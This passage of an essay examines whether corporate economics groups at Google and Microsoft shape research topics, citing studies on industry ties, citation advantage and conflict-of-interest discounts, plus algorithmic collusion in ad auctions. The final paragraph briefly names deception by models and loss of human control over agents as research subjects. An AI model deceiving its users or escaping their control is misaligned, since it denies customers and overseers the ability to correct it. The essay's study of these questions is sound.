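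University researchers have had to study this problem without seeing the companies' software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that earlier experiments used Q-learning or other simple programs. The main bidding systems on large ad platforms instead spread a fixed budget over many auctions. The people who know those systems best work for the platforms, so if caution keeps them from publishing on collusion, outsiders cannot easily do the research in their place.

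Regulators would benefit from such work. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, says a recent theoretical paper matters because regulators find it very hard to object to high prices when they cannot point to a threat or an agreement.

### Studies of industry influence

Larger studies have looked for industry influence in neighbouring fields. The closest to the question of topic choice is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49 percent of the articles had an author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 percent of the articles disclosed such a tie.

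Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the articles by the literature they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies drew attention away from their products and towards their users, but it could also arise if they simply funded people who already studied misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

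Their method cannot compare researchers within the Microsoft and Google groups, because all of them have industry ties. Still, the result resembles a pattern in advertising research. Company economists wrote a lot about reserve prices and bidding but little about the platform's power over its customers, which was central to the two antitrust cases.

Universities may neglect some of the same subjects. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind, with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. Based on their totals, safety and reliability papers made up about 18 percent of the companies' output and 13 percent of the universities'.

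The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical uses and copyright, but so did only 6 percent of university papers. A wish to protect products cannot explain the universities' low figure. Strauss and colleagues stress that outsiders lack data on how people use AI products, which may partly explain it. Microsoft's simulated market fits the pattern of testing before release, but its Copilot experiment at 66 firms does not.

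Business interests may also influence university research through academic fashion. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to trace the funding of 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none.

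If researchers build on the papers they cite, a company can influence a field by supporting a small part of it. But industry-funded papers may attract citations because they are better or used more computing power. The data stop before the recent work on language-model agents and do not include EC. Company employees may have no outside funding to acknowledge, so the method probably misses many of their papers.

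In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers trust economists with conflicts of interest. They described research findings to economists and members of the American public, then revealed a randomly chosen fact about the author or the data and asked whether it changed the reader's trust.

| What readers learned | Change in trust |
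|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The data were private | −20% |
| The data were private and the result favoured the company that supplied them | −27% |
| The company kept the right to review the results | −52% |
| The company waived that right | +12% |
| The data were public | +4% |

Raising the fee a hundredfold made only a modest difference. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a worry about wishful thinking better than a worry that economists sell their conclusions. A company's right to review results did far more damage than the larger fee, which matters for papers that go through Google's reviews.

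These figures measure trust, not bias or topic choice. Barrios and colleagues looked for evidence of bias in medicine, where industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely to report significant results that benefited the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomized trials than in observational studies. By that standard, the Copilot experiment deserves more confidence than Varian's analysis of Google's private auction records.

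Conflicts of interest were also less common in theoretical papers than in empirical ones in the two economics journals that Barrios and colleagues checked. A company cannot easily change the result of a proof. But the author still decides whose benefit counts as welfare, and a theorem about advertisers' welfare can be correct even if the people who see the ads are worse off.

### What company access made possible

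The companies can reasonably answer that their platforms made good research possible. Google Research's *Economics and Electronic Commerce* describes billions of advertising transactions a day among millions of advertisers with different aims as a "unique opportunity to test and refine economic principles". Microsoft Research expects its full-time economists to advance economics and to "have impact within Microsoft".

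The field experiments on reserve prices support this argument. The business supplied both the question and the means to answer it, and outsiders could not have run the experiments. The one on Google's ad exchange led to a better model of bidders, which was useful to people outside Google.

Company access matters less for current research on language-model agents, because outsiders can use the same models and Microsoft's simulator. But outsiders lack records of what agents buy for real customers and of who pays to influence those purchases. These records will become more important as more people shop through agents.

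Counting each group's papers by topic would test the four explanations better than looking at a few prominent projects. Google Research's page on electronic commerce shows only four recent papers, all from 2024 and one of them about autobidding, which is too few for this purpose. A useful count would include every paper from 2023 to 2026, classified by its main question, and a comparison with university groups in the same field.

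It should also include work on deception by models, human oversight and loss of control, where the explanations lead to different predictions. If product need drives the choice of questions, the groups should study these subjects, because companies that sell agents need to know whether customers can control them. Auction theorists would leave most of this work to others if they chose questions to suit their skills.
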